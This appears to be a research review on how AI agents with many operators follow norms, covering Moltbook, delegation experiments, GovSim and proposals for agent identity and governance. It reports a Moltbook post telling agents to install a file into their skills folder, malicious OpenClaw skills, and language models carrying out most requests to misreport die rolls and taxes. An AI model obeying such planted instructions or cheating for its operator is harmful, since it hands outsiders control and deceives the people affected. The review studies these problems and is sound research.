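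People often couldn't tell who was behind an agent on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts controlled a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A security hole also let people post as any agent. Operators were supposed to verify their agents by email and with a post on X, but *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) found verified X identifiers for only 35 percent of the agents with profiles.

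To estimate how much people directed their agents, Li measured how regularly each agent posted, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. The result should be low for an agent on a timer and high for one that posts whenever its operator tells it to. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8 percent scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence.

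This estimate is shaky. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study, and a gap that long can make a regular agent look irregular. An agent with ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 would score about 1.5 if the calculation included the outage. An agent can also look irregular if it skips a post when its timer goes off. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites another study that did not reliably find the four-hour rhythm in the posts. However, Li shows that many of the agents that returned first after the outage had posted irregularly, as one would expect if attentive people were running them.

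Li's evidence on coordinated spam is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments, often within a second of one another. After the site intervened, their share fell to 0.5 percent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes two apparent spam campaigns, both on 31 January, that produced 7,179 posts. One harmful post in its data told agents to download a file into their skills folder, which could have given an outsider lasting control over any agent that obeyed.

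The agents did little to moderate one another. They could downvote posts and comments, but only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. However, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that posts with risky instructions drew more replies that upheld norms, and suggests that the agents were beginning to regulate themselves. Both findings can be true, since a warning in a reply does not remove a post. The warnings may come from the language models' training, in which case they are not evidence of a norm that arose on Moltbook.

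The site's own rules had more effect, though it is hard to say how much. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to the instructions and concluded that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not, but three of their cases are less clear-cut.

On 8 February the site limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Their average number of first-day actions fell by 88 percent, from 32.9 to 4.0. But commenting fell across the whole site at about the same time, from a peak of 2.2 million comments a day to fewer than 10,000. New agents still averaged 3.6 posts on their first day, above the limit, so either the site did not enforce it on everyone or the researchers counted the first day differently.

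Six days later, the site told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its largest community. Posts promoting it fell by 83 percent, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the community's posts only fell from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. The community's total posts must therefore have fallen by about 80 percent, so most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts probably had little to do with the new rule.

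The clearest success came around 1 March, when the site added a line to its checklist advising agents not to post just because some time had passed. The number of posts fell by 48 percent. Few agents had followed earlier advice to upvote good posts, which was in a reference file. Whether agents followed an instruction may have depended on its being in the checklist they carried out at every visit, not on how strict it was. But the checklist also changed in other ways, so the new line may not explain the whole fall.

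Few operators stayed on Moltbook long enough to build a community. More than 120,000 accounts posted in its first 40 days, but *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted only 3,479 authors on the site in 15 days in April and May. The most active tenth of them wrote 78 percent of the posts. Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March. According to The Decoder, a Meta executive valued it as a registry that ties agents to their human owners, though that was the part that had worked least well.

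### Identity, repeated dealings and exclusion

Norms may work among rivals and strangers only if people can identify an operator, expect to deal with them again, and can exclude them. The table shows how far each ecosystem met these conditions.

| Ecosystem | Identifiable operators | Repeated dealings | Exclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawlers with known names | Yes | Yes | Possible by blocking | Many obey, some don't |
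| Anonymous crawlers | No | Hard to tell | Easy to evade | Little compliance |
| Ethereum trading bots | Accounts but usually not people | Yes | Very difficult | Restraint that benefits the bots |
| Open-source contributors | Usually an account | For regulars, not newcomers | Easy for maintainers | Not measured |
| Moltbook agents | About a third verified | Rare | By the site's owner | Little moderation by agents |

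The crawlers best fit the idea that identification leads to good behaviour, but they do not prove it. Operators who intend to obey robots.txt have less reason to hide, so good behaviour may also lead to identification. Nor does identification guarantee compliance. Apple's crawler gave its name and Apple had promised that it would comply, but it still ignored the full ban in most of its requests.

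On Ethereum, repeated dealings seem to have produced a kind of norm among rivals, since they kept their bids down. But they did so for their own benefit, and failed bids still took up block space. People who deal with one another repeatedly may develop norms that protect only themselves.

On Ethereum, changing incentives did more than appealing to conscience. With sealed bids, bots paid nothing for failed bids, and those bids stayed out of the blocks. On Base, higher fees probably discouraged some speculative attempts. These two cases don't show whether incentives generally matter more than shared values, because nobody measured the operators' values in any of the four ecosystems. Moltbook's owner reduced posting by changing the agents' instructions, without paying or penalising their operators, and there was no sign that the operators had come to care more.

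Each of the more effective changes also depended on someone who controlled a point that every agent had to pass through. Block builders can leave out losing bids, Base can set a minimum price, maintainers can refuse a proposal, and Moltbook's owner could rewrite the checklist. The open web has no such point. A company such as Cloudflare can provide one for the sites it serves, but it would then have some of the power over crawlers that a few builders now have over Ethereum's traders.

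## Experiments with artificial agents and the people who instruct them

In a live ecosystem such as Moltbook, researchers seldom know what an operator told an agent to do, and they cannot give half the operators different rules. In a laboratory, they can control both the instructions and the rules. Some experiments study how people instruct agents that act for them, and therefore whether operators' norms reach their agents at all. In others, researchers write all the instructions and study how groups of language-model agents behave under different rules.

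### People who program an agent in advance

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch expected that people might act more selfishly through a machine, because earlier research had found that they did so through human intermediaries. Instead, the 1,225 volunteers in their experiments acted less selfishly through a machine, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

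Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played online in groups of four. Each imagined sitting in a stopped car and chose between the comfort of air conditioning and the environmental benefit of leaving it off. Half decided on the spot, while the other half programmed a self-driving car in advance. The situation came up ten times, and the people who programmed the car left the air conditioning off significantly more often, whether or not they rated themselves as selfish.

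Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that, in the later experiments, programming made the immediate reward less prominent in people's thinking, which may explain why they cooperated more. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game and appeared in an abstract game without cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation when people programmed a vehicle in advance.

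*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game closer to a commons. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that everyone loses it all.

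A fair share is 2 units a round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player has a one in ten chance of keeping 40 units and otherwise gets nothing, an average of 4. The group does much better by reaching the target, but each player would prefer that the others contribute the units needed.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
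| Agents that participants picked from five types | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Agents that participants configured themselves | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Delegation seems to help, but the number of groups is small. In total, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

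Participants choosing among ready-made agents, which had only letters for names, picked those that always gave 4 units, or that gave when others did, more often than a model based on human play predicted. The agent that never gave was chosen less often than predicted. Among the 48 people who configured their own agents, only 8 percent built one that never gave, while about 41 percent built one that mainly compensated when the others gave too little.

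Much of the same team then ran a larger test, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 460 people in 115 groups of four and lowered the risk of losing everything to 50 percent. Some groups could choose among three contributions each round and others among five. With five options, 91 percent of the groups that played directly reached the target, compared with only about half of those that delegated. With three, success rates did not differ significantly.

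The delegating groups with five choices failed because their totals varied widely, even though their average contribution was close to the target. If totals scatter evenly around a target, half of them fall short. People who play directly can see in round nine that the account is 6 units short and make up the difference. An agent can do this only if its owner thought of it beforehand.

Each group then played an unexpected second game, and owners could change their agents' settings first. Owners whose group had failed raised their contributions much more than those whose group had succeeded, but groups that had failed while playing directly tended to give less the second time. Operators can similarly correct a bot between runs after reading a complaint.

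### Vague instructions and dishonest agents

Delegation had a worse effect in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which gave people a chance to cheat for money. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

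The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Directly | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

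A second study, of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures. Köbis and colleagues explain the figures by whether each method makes people spell out the cheating. To cheat with rules, a person has to write that a 1 should become a 6, whereas a person using the dial can ask for profit without saying how the machine should get it.

The last figure probably exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the most accurate one counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have looked honest 14 percent of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

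Most operators of language-model agents give instructions in ordinary sentences, so in a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, a share similar to that for the written rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to.

Human and AI agents differed much more in their responses. In the die task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people acting as agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95 percent of these requests in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. Nearly all agents of both kinds reported honestly when asked to.

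These models therefore passed on their operators' norms quite faithfully, whether good or bad. A human assistant's own norms can stop a dishonest employer. If an agent offers no such resistance, its operator's norms matter more.

Adding rules to the instructions could restore some honesty. A general reminder about fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's behaviour, but the three newer models still mostly complied with requests to cheat in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed after the operator's own instructions, worked best, but someone has to write such a ban for each task. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may respond differently.

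### Why delegation helps in some experiments and hurts in others

Part of the conflict comes from different baselines. When people reported the die roll themselves, 95 percent were honest, so delegation could hardly have made them more honest. In the common-account game, a third of the groups that played directly failed, so delegation had room to improve the result.

The incentives also differed. With a 90 percent risk of losing everything, a player has a selfish reason to help reach the target. At 50 percent this reason disappears, because a player who gives nothing keeps 40 units half the time, for an average of 20, which is what a fair contributor keeps in a successful group. A false report of a die roll pays more than a true one, and nobody in the experiment checks it.

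Deciding in advance can also protect cooperation from anger. In the common-account game, people who see someone else give nothing may stop giving too, whereas an agent keeps to its settings. This protection doesn't matter when a person reports a die roll, because there is nobody to betray them. The review by Fernández Domingos and colleagues describes a study by de Melo in which people acted as fairly when they wrote down their choices for every situation beforehand as when they programmed an agent. This suggests that planning helps and that the agent itself may add little.

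Which agents people choose also seems to depend on the task. Köbis and colleagues let participants choose agents after seeing how the agents had reported earlier rolls, and participants preferred the dishonest ones. In the common-account game, most people preferred agents that contributed. A marketplace for agents could therefore favour cooperative agents where operators depend on one another and dishonest agents where they don't.

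Delegation might also weaken norms by changing how other people treat the operator. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* tested one version of this by comparing how people behaved when their partner had chosen to let a language model decide and when the model had taken over at random. People were about equally considerate in both cases.

These experiments show that operators' wishes reach their agents and that the form of instructions affects what operators ask for. They show much less about the effects of community norms. Köbis and colleagues recruited Americans and left differences between cultures to later research. To test whether a community's norms pass to its agents, researchers would have to measure the norms of several communities separately, as the public goods experiment in sixteen cities did, and then ask members of each to instruct the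 same model for the same task.

### Five agents and a lake

Other researchers have left people out and put language-model agents in charge of a shared resource. Many of them build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month goes as follows:

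1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The software carries out all the catches at once and then shows everyone who took what.
3. The agents discuss the results freely.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses for good. A group survives if the lake lasts 12 months.

The group can take 50 tons a month forever, because the other 50 double to 100. At 10 tons each, every agent has 120 tons after a year. If they take 11 tons each instead, the stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30 tons, and the agents catch the last of it in the fourth month. Each ends up with 39 tons, about a third as much.

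The researchers also used the same arithmetic in scenarios about a pasture and a polluted river. They ran each of the three versions five times per model, for a total of 15 runs per model. Each run used five copies of the same model. The table shows the results for some of the models.

| Model | Runs that survived | Average months survived | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
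| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.1 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20 |

An average catch of 20 tons per agent means the five agents took essentially all 100 tons at the start. In the main comparison by Piatti and colleagues, six other models also had a survival rate of zero.

When the researchers removed discussion, agents based on the four best models overused the resource by about 22 percent more. In the earlier discussions, agents had mostly negotiated and shared information, and they had usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

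Adding one sentence to each agent's memory extended survival by an average of four months. The sentence was a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues connect it to the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped more by saving them a calculation than by prompting moral reasoning.

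In the variation closest to adding an operator with different norms, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5, which could easily be chance. The agents' average catch fell by almost half, and the catches became much less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a lot at first but reduced its catch after the others objected.

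*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes an extension of the fishery in which five agents propose rules and vote on them, and the software enforces the result. The rules can penalise excessive catches, transfer resources between agents or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of communities that survived with all five members by 22.5 percentage points.

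The advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed all five agents, partly because no sharing rule can keep five agents alive on food for four. Even so, the result is a reason to judge institutions in hard times as well as good ones.

### Rewards, punishments and the choice of institution

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, each agent joined either a sanctioning group, whose members could reward or punish one another, or a group without sanctions.

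Each agent then got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's project. The software multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. If all seven agents were in one group, each token contributed returned 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it and produced a net gain of 0.6 tokens for the group as a whole. In the sanctioning group, agents could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the agent being punished.

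Without punishment, each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. Punishment destroys four tokens at a time, one from the punisher and three from the target, so we can work out how much the agents lost to it from their average earnings. The last column of the table is calculated this way from the published averages.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Joined the sanctioning group | Average earnings | Lost to punishment |
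|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 | about 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 | about 3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 | about 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 | about 11 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | about 5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 | about 2 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 | about 2 |
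| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 | about 3 |

The four models that contributed the most are conventional language models. The others are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a similar experiment, people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. They relied more on punishment than on rewards, whereas every model gave more rewards.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. The comparison between conventional and reasoning models supports this, but the results for the three versions of o3-mini do not. Their contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but their earnings fell because they punished more. With the most reasoning, the agents earned less than if they had contributed nothing and punished no one. Ostrom and her colleagues had seen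 people waste their gains on fines in the same way. However, the results for o3-mini's high reasoning setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

In the table, models that joined the sanctioning group more often generally contributed more. However, the o3-mini agents at the medium setting always joined it and contributed only 11 tokens, while GPT-4o mini joined it much less often and contributed 15. The overall pattern does not establish that the group made agents cooperate, because the agents chose their group. A model that tends to cooperate may both contribute more and prefer a group in which others can reward it. To measure the institution's effect, researchers would have to assign agents to the groups at random.

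The experiment can't measure the effect of reputation either. Agents saw what the others had done, but the software changed everyone's label each round, so no agent could recognise a past free rider.

### Does the model matter more than the institution?

The results so far make the choice of model look more important.

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model in GovSim | Survival ranged from 0 to 53% |
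| The model in the public goods game | Contributions ranged from 5.4 to 18.7 tokens |
| No discussion in GovSim | About 22% more overuse |
| One selfish newcomer in GovSim | Survival fell from 53 to 33% |
| Self-made rules, with plenty of fish | Survival of intact groups rose by 22.5 points |

But how much a factor seems to matter depends on how widely researchers vary it. The models in GovSim ranged from small ones that emptied the lake at once to the best of early 2024, while most of the rule changes were modest. If the software refused any catch above 10 tons, every group would survive the year, whichever model it used. As with trading bots on Ethereum, when agents cannot break a rule, their dispositions matter much less.

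In the 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution". They note that agents share tools, databases, computing power and code, which are open to overuse and free riding, like a shared pasture. Developers mostly train models to respond well to individual people. Agents that each meet that standard can still harm one another as a group, so testing them one at a time will miss the problem.

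The position paper concentrates on sanctions but does not call for more punishment. Sanctions need institutions that make their purpose clear, keep them proportionate and allow mistakes to be reversed. The paper therefore proposes repeated experiments that vary the model, the resource, the mix of agents, the means of enforcement and the ways to repair a breakdown. The researchers say on their poster that they do not yet have all the answers, and the paper is best read as a research plan.

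Other papers have reached similar conclusions. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that training may have only a limited effect on how models behave as agents, and that developers should also design the roles, incentives and accountability around them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for systematic comparisons of institutions.

Piatti and colleagues, however, gave each model short problems about the simulation and found that its score predicted how long its groups survived. Scores on problems in which a single agent had to choose a sustainable catch accounted for 92 percent of the variation between models. Models have improved greatly since 2024, and if agents empty the lake because they can't work out what will happen next month, better models will solve the problem without any new institution.

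Better reasoning should help in GovSim because restraint there is usually in an agent's own interest. If four agents keep taking 10 tons and the fifth takes 11, the lake collapses in the sixth month, and the fifth agent ends up with at most 66 tons instead of 120. A selfish agent with enough foresight would hold back at least until the last month, unless it expected the others to make up for its excess.

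In the public goods game, foresight gives a selfish agent no reason to contribute unless it expects rewards or punishments. Each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens, so without those incentives a selfish agent that understands the game will contribute nothing. o1-mini's explanation of its choice followed much the same reasoning. More capable models could therefore end the waste caused by miscalculation but make free riding more common.

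Training could address free riding directly, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper when they write that cooperation may need "targeted alignment". Without being told to cooperate, the Llama agents contributed about as much as people did, so a model can clearly have a tendency to cooperate. But in a shared ecosystem, operators choose their own models and instructions. An operator who wants to exploit the others can pick a less cooperative model or tell the agent to maximise profit, as the researchers did with the newcomer at the lake. Training can be enough only if nearly every model in use has it and it still works when an operator's instructions conflict with it.

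### How far the results carry over

The simulated communities are unusually uniform. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that researchers often use one model per group because more capable agents might lead or exploit the rest, which would confound the results. But copies of one model are likely to interpret a proposal in the same way and make the same mistakes. They may agree more easily than agents run by strangers would, and a single error can ruin the whole group.

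Agents in GovSim also have equal rights to the fish, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out. Operators of real agents may differ greatly in money, computing power and control over the platform. The same paper cites a comparison with twenty datasets on human behaviour, in which even the best models matched people only modestly. Experiments with language models are therefore a poor substitute for experiments with people, but they can still show how the models behave.

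The games last only 12 months or 15 rounds. Agents can agree on a limit in that time, but the games are too short to show whether it would last through a change of members or a software update.

Prompts can also reveal that the agent is being tested. The instructions in the public goods experiment began by telling the agent that it was "participating in a public goods game". The model was probably trained on many descriptions of this game, including the textbook conclusion that a selfish player contributes nothing. Its answer may reflect those descriptions more than what it would do with a shared server. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested Llama and o1-mini on a version told as a story, the contrast between the two models largely remained.

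The simulations leave out human operators, which is their most important omission for studying operators' norms. When a simulated lake collapses, nobody loses money or gets an angry message from a neighbour. The delegation experiments involve real people and small real payments, but their agents mostly follow fixed settings, and the participants cannot complain to one another or change the rules.

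An experiment could study artificial agents and the people who instruct them together. Operators from communities with different norms would write instructions for language-model agents that share one resource, with the operators' own money at stake. Researchers would randomly assign some groups to a system in which operators could see complaints and revise their instructions. If this system raised the share of groups whose resource survived from 50 to 70 percent, the researchers would need about 90 groups in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, GovSim's main results are based on 15 runs per model.

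## Proposals for governing AI agents with many operators

Agents already shop and make payments on behalf of people and companies, so businesses and public bodies have begun to write rules for them without waiting for better experiments. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned a long report on the subject, which Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute completed in August 2026. They describe possible controls and who could operate each one. They make no policy recommendations, and the report does not commit the government to anything.

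Reid and colleagues sort systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In a marketplace or partnership, several organisations accept common rules, set partly by contract and partly by shared software. The open internet may have no common rules, so they advise treating every unknown agent there as a possible adversary. They say little about operators' norms because they do not examine cases in which the people behind an agent do not follow the agreed rules.

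The table lists the main mechanisms. The last column is inference from how each one works, not measurement.

| Mechanism | Who would run it | Likely cost to an honest small operator |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | An issuer of credentials, or operators through their own web domains | Some programming, and less privacy |
| Admission | The platform's owner or its members | Tests, paperwork and delay |
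| Stated scope of action | The operator sets it and the receiving service checks it | More refused requests and confirmations |
| Rate limits | The platform's owner | Little, unless many operators share one limit |
| Shared logs and incident reports | The platform's owner or its members | Staff time and exposure of business information |
| Complaint and appeal | The platform's owner, then an arbitrator | Someone has to answer promptly |
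| Suspension | Software at first, then people | Lost business if it is a mistake |
| Liability | Contracts and courts | Insurance and legal advice |

### Identification and registries

A crawler can give a false name, which is one weakness of robots.txt. Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing web requests, makes impersonation much harder. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed place on a web domain. The bot signs its requests with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature.

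For this, a small operator needs little more than a domain name and some programming. But it offers weak protection against dishonest operators, who can buy another domain after a ban. To make a ban last, somebody has to check who controls each key.

Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted body issues identities to AI agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free, automated certificates for secure connections. A company that runs an agent platform can issue identities to its own agents, but it has no incentive to do so for an agent that a hobbyist runs at home. Cancelling an identity is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works badly for agents that run for months.

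Several groups are building parts of such a system. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a scheme that connects an agent's name to a web domain, a certificate and a public log. The scheme's specifications are still drafts. The *ARD Specification* covers registries where agents can search for tools and other agents, and sets rules for tying each entry to its publisher. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a new name for an identity framework donated to the foundation. McConvey's *Agents are going rogue* (2026) adds GLEIF, which oversees identifiers for companies, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards.

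A registry can show who published a tool without showing that the tool is safe. Ruan cites an attack on the OpenClaw ecosystem involving 1,184 malicious skills, add-ons that give agents new abilities. Somebody therefore has to remove bad entries as well as record who published them.

Official standards are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST, the US standards institute, contains questions for industry about how to identify agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), but in November the demonstration project was still only planned. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not aim to manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. The project will probably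 help companies control their own agents before it helps websites deal with agents run by strangers.

More standards bodies are involved than a small operator could follow. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists eight and leaves out various industry groups. The W3C and IETF, which set many of the technical standards for the web and the internet, duplicate each other's work directly less than one might expect. But Reid and colleagues warn that vendors may implement the same standard in incompatible ways.

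Identification can also reveal too much about the people who use agents. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs to know only that the agent is allowed to buy the ticket, but identifiers that work across many services could let somebody piece together the rest.

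### Admission and scope of action

A shared platform may require an operator to pass a test before its agent can take part. Reid and colleagues suggest testing the members' agents together, which could reveal a clash between two agents. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, by contrast, arranges trials of one bot at a time.

Tests and audits have fixed costs, which are hardest on small operators. If a marketplace requires a yearly audit that costs $20,000, the audit costs 2 cents per sale for an operator with a million sales a year and $10 per sale for one with 2,000.

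An identified and admitted agent can still exceed its authority. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with permission to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its operator notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its permission only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the operator time to cancel.

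Both sides also have to interpret the terms in the same way. In another of the report's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent both work from the quantity "18" and the date "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent is ordering 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, but the supplier's agent records 18 crates for 3 July.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends that a service receiving an agent's request verify the operator's signature, confirm that the user's permission covers that exact action, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap. Such caps matter most when an agent works inside a customer's ordinary browser, where the service may be unable to tell that software is involved.

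Parts of these proposals are already in use. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a payment system for agents in Australia that lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe introduced similar systems at about the same time.

### Records, complaints and liability

When agents from two companies cause a problem together, each company usually has only its own half of the record. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that no member can secretly alter, in which each operator signs the entries for its own agents. The signature stops an operator from later denying that it made an entry, though it does not prove that the entry is true.

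Technical work on such records has barely begun. In November 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) held a session on auditing agents' actions. According to the IETF agenda, the effort was not yet a working group, and the session allowed no presentations of draft solutions.

Public incident databases mostly contain failures that were already public, because companies fear that reporting others would harm their reputations. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that shared platforms require their members to report incidents. If reporting stayed voluntary, a small operator that reported its failures could look less reliable than a large one that didn't.

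To handle complaints, they recommend that contracts name an arbitrator, define what counts as evidence and allow time to cancel large deals. Loosemore also recommends that the service send the person a receipt, since people cannot challenge a purchase they don't know about.

Reid and colleagues treat liability as something to allocate by contract, and leave the wider legal questions to lawyers and regulators. One of those questions is what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a shared system to stop a failure from spreading and interrupted other people's business. Uncertainty about this could discourage operators from acting in an emergency.

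### Two purchasing agents and a booking system

Suppose a supplier's booking system can answer 60 requests a minute, and its ordinary customers send 20. Company A's purchasing agent sends another 30 as it looks for earlier delivery slots, and the system still answers every request. Then company B starts an agent that does the same. The total rises to 80, so a quarter of all requests fail.

Both agents retry every failed request a minute later, on top of their usual 30. The load reaches 95 requests in the second minute and about 119 in the fourth, when half of the ordinary customers' requests also fail.

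Without identification, the supplier may see only a flood of requests from a cloud service that hosts agents for many companies. Blocking the service would also shut out small customers who use it. A and B each notice slow bookings but know nothing about the other's agent. A's staff might tell its agent to try more often.

If the supplier can tell the two companies apart, it can limit each agent to 20 requests a minute. Those requests and the 20 ordinary ones would then exactly match what the system can answer, provided that refusing the excess takes almost no capacity. An automatic limit works within seconds. If the supplier only sent messages and both companies took four hours to respond, more than 2,400 ordinary requests would fail in the meantime.

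The supplier still doesn't know why the agents send so many requests. A's operator can explain through a complaint channel that its agent has no other way to find out when a slot becomes free. The supplier could then send a notice whenever one does. If each agent then asks only once a minute, the total load falls to 22, and nobody needs the limit any more.

Suspension becomes useful if B ignores the messages and opens extra accounts to get around the limit. Once the supplier has traced the accounts to B, it could suspend B's agent for an hour, then for a day after another offence, and end its access only after a person has reviewed the record. B's staff could still book by hand. If the supplier's first penalty had been a permanent ban, it might have banned both companies on the first morning, even though neither agent would have overloaded the system alone.

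That also complicates liability. Removing either agent would have cut the original load to only 50, so each company can blame the other. With 30 agents sending two requests each, removing any one of them would hardly matter. Reid and colleagues note that some harms have no decisive contributor whom a victim could pursue. If the supplier's terms set a limit, it would at least be clear which operators had exceeded it.

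The supplier could reserve a small part of its capacity for agents without signatures to share, rather than exclude them. Small customers could still book, and someone who invented a thousand identities could fill only that part.

### What one open ecosystem lacks

The supplier in this example controls its own system. Ruan asks which institutions are missing where nobody has such control, and examines the ecosystem around OpenClaw, including Moltbook. Ruan uses the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into four, and each of those into four again, which gives 64 items to look for.

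Public documents showed evidence of at most 12 of the items, or 19 percent. Under different assumptions, the figure ranged from 17 to 30 percent. The ecosystem had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and Ruan found nothing that connected the existing parts. The largest gaps concerned common goals and values. Protocols for agent payments and communication had a similar pattern of gaps.

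Ruan acknowledges that the 19 percent represents potential, not working institutions. Parsons's theory also assumes that societies tend to hold together, but some agents may treat every rule as an obstacle to get around. Ruan therefore offers the list as a design specification, not a prediction that agents will comply with it.

Another weakness of the score is that a missing function may not be one the agents need. Ruan finds "kinship and socialization" missing even from five existing governance frameworks combined, including the European Union's AI Act, but purchasing agents may not need it. To find out which gaps matter, researchers would have to compare several ecosystems and measure how much waste each produces.

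### Who should make the rules

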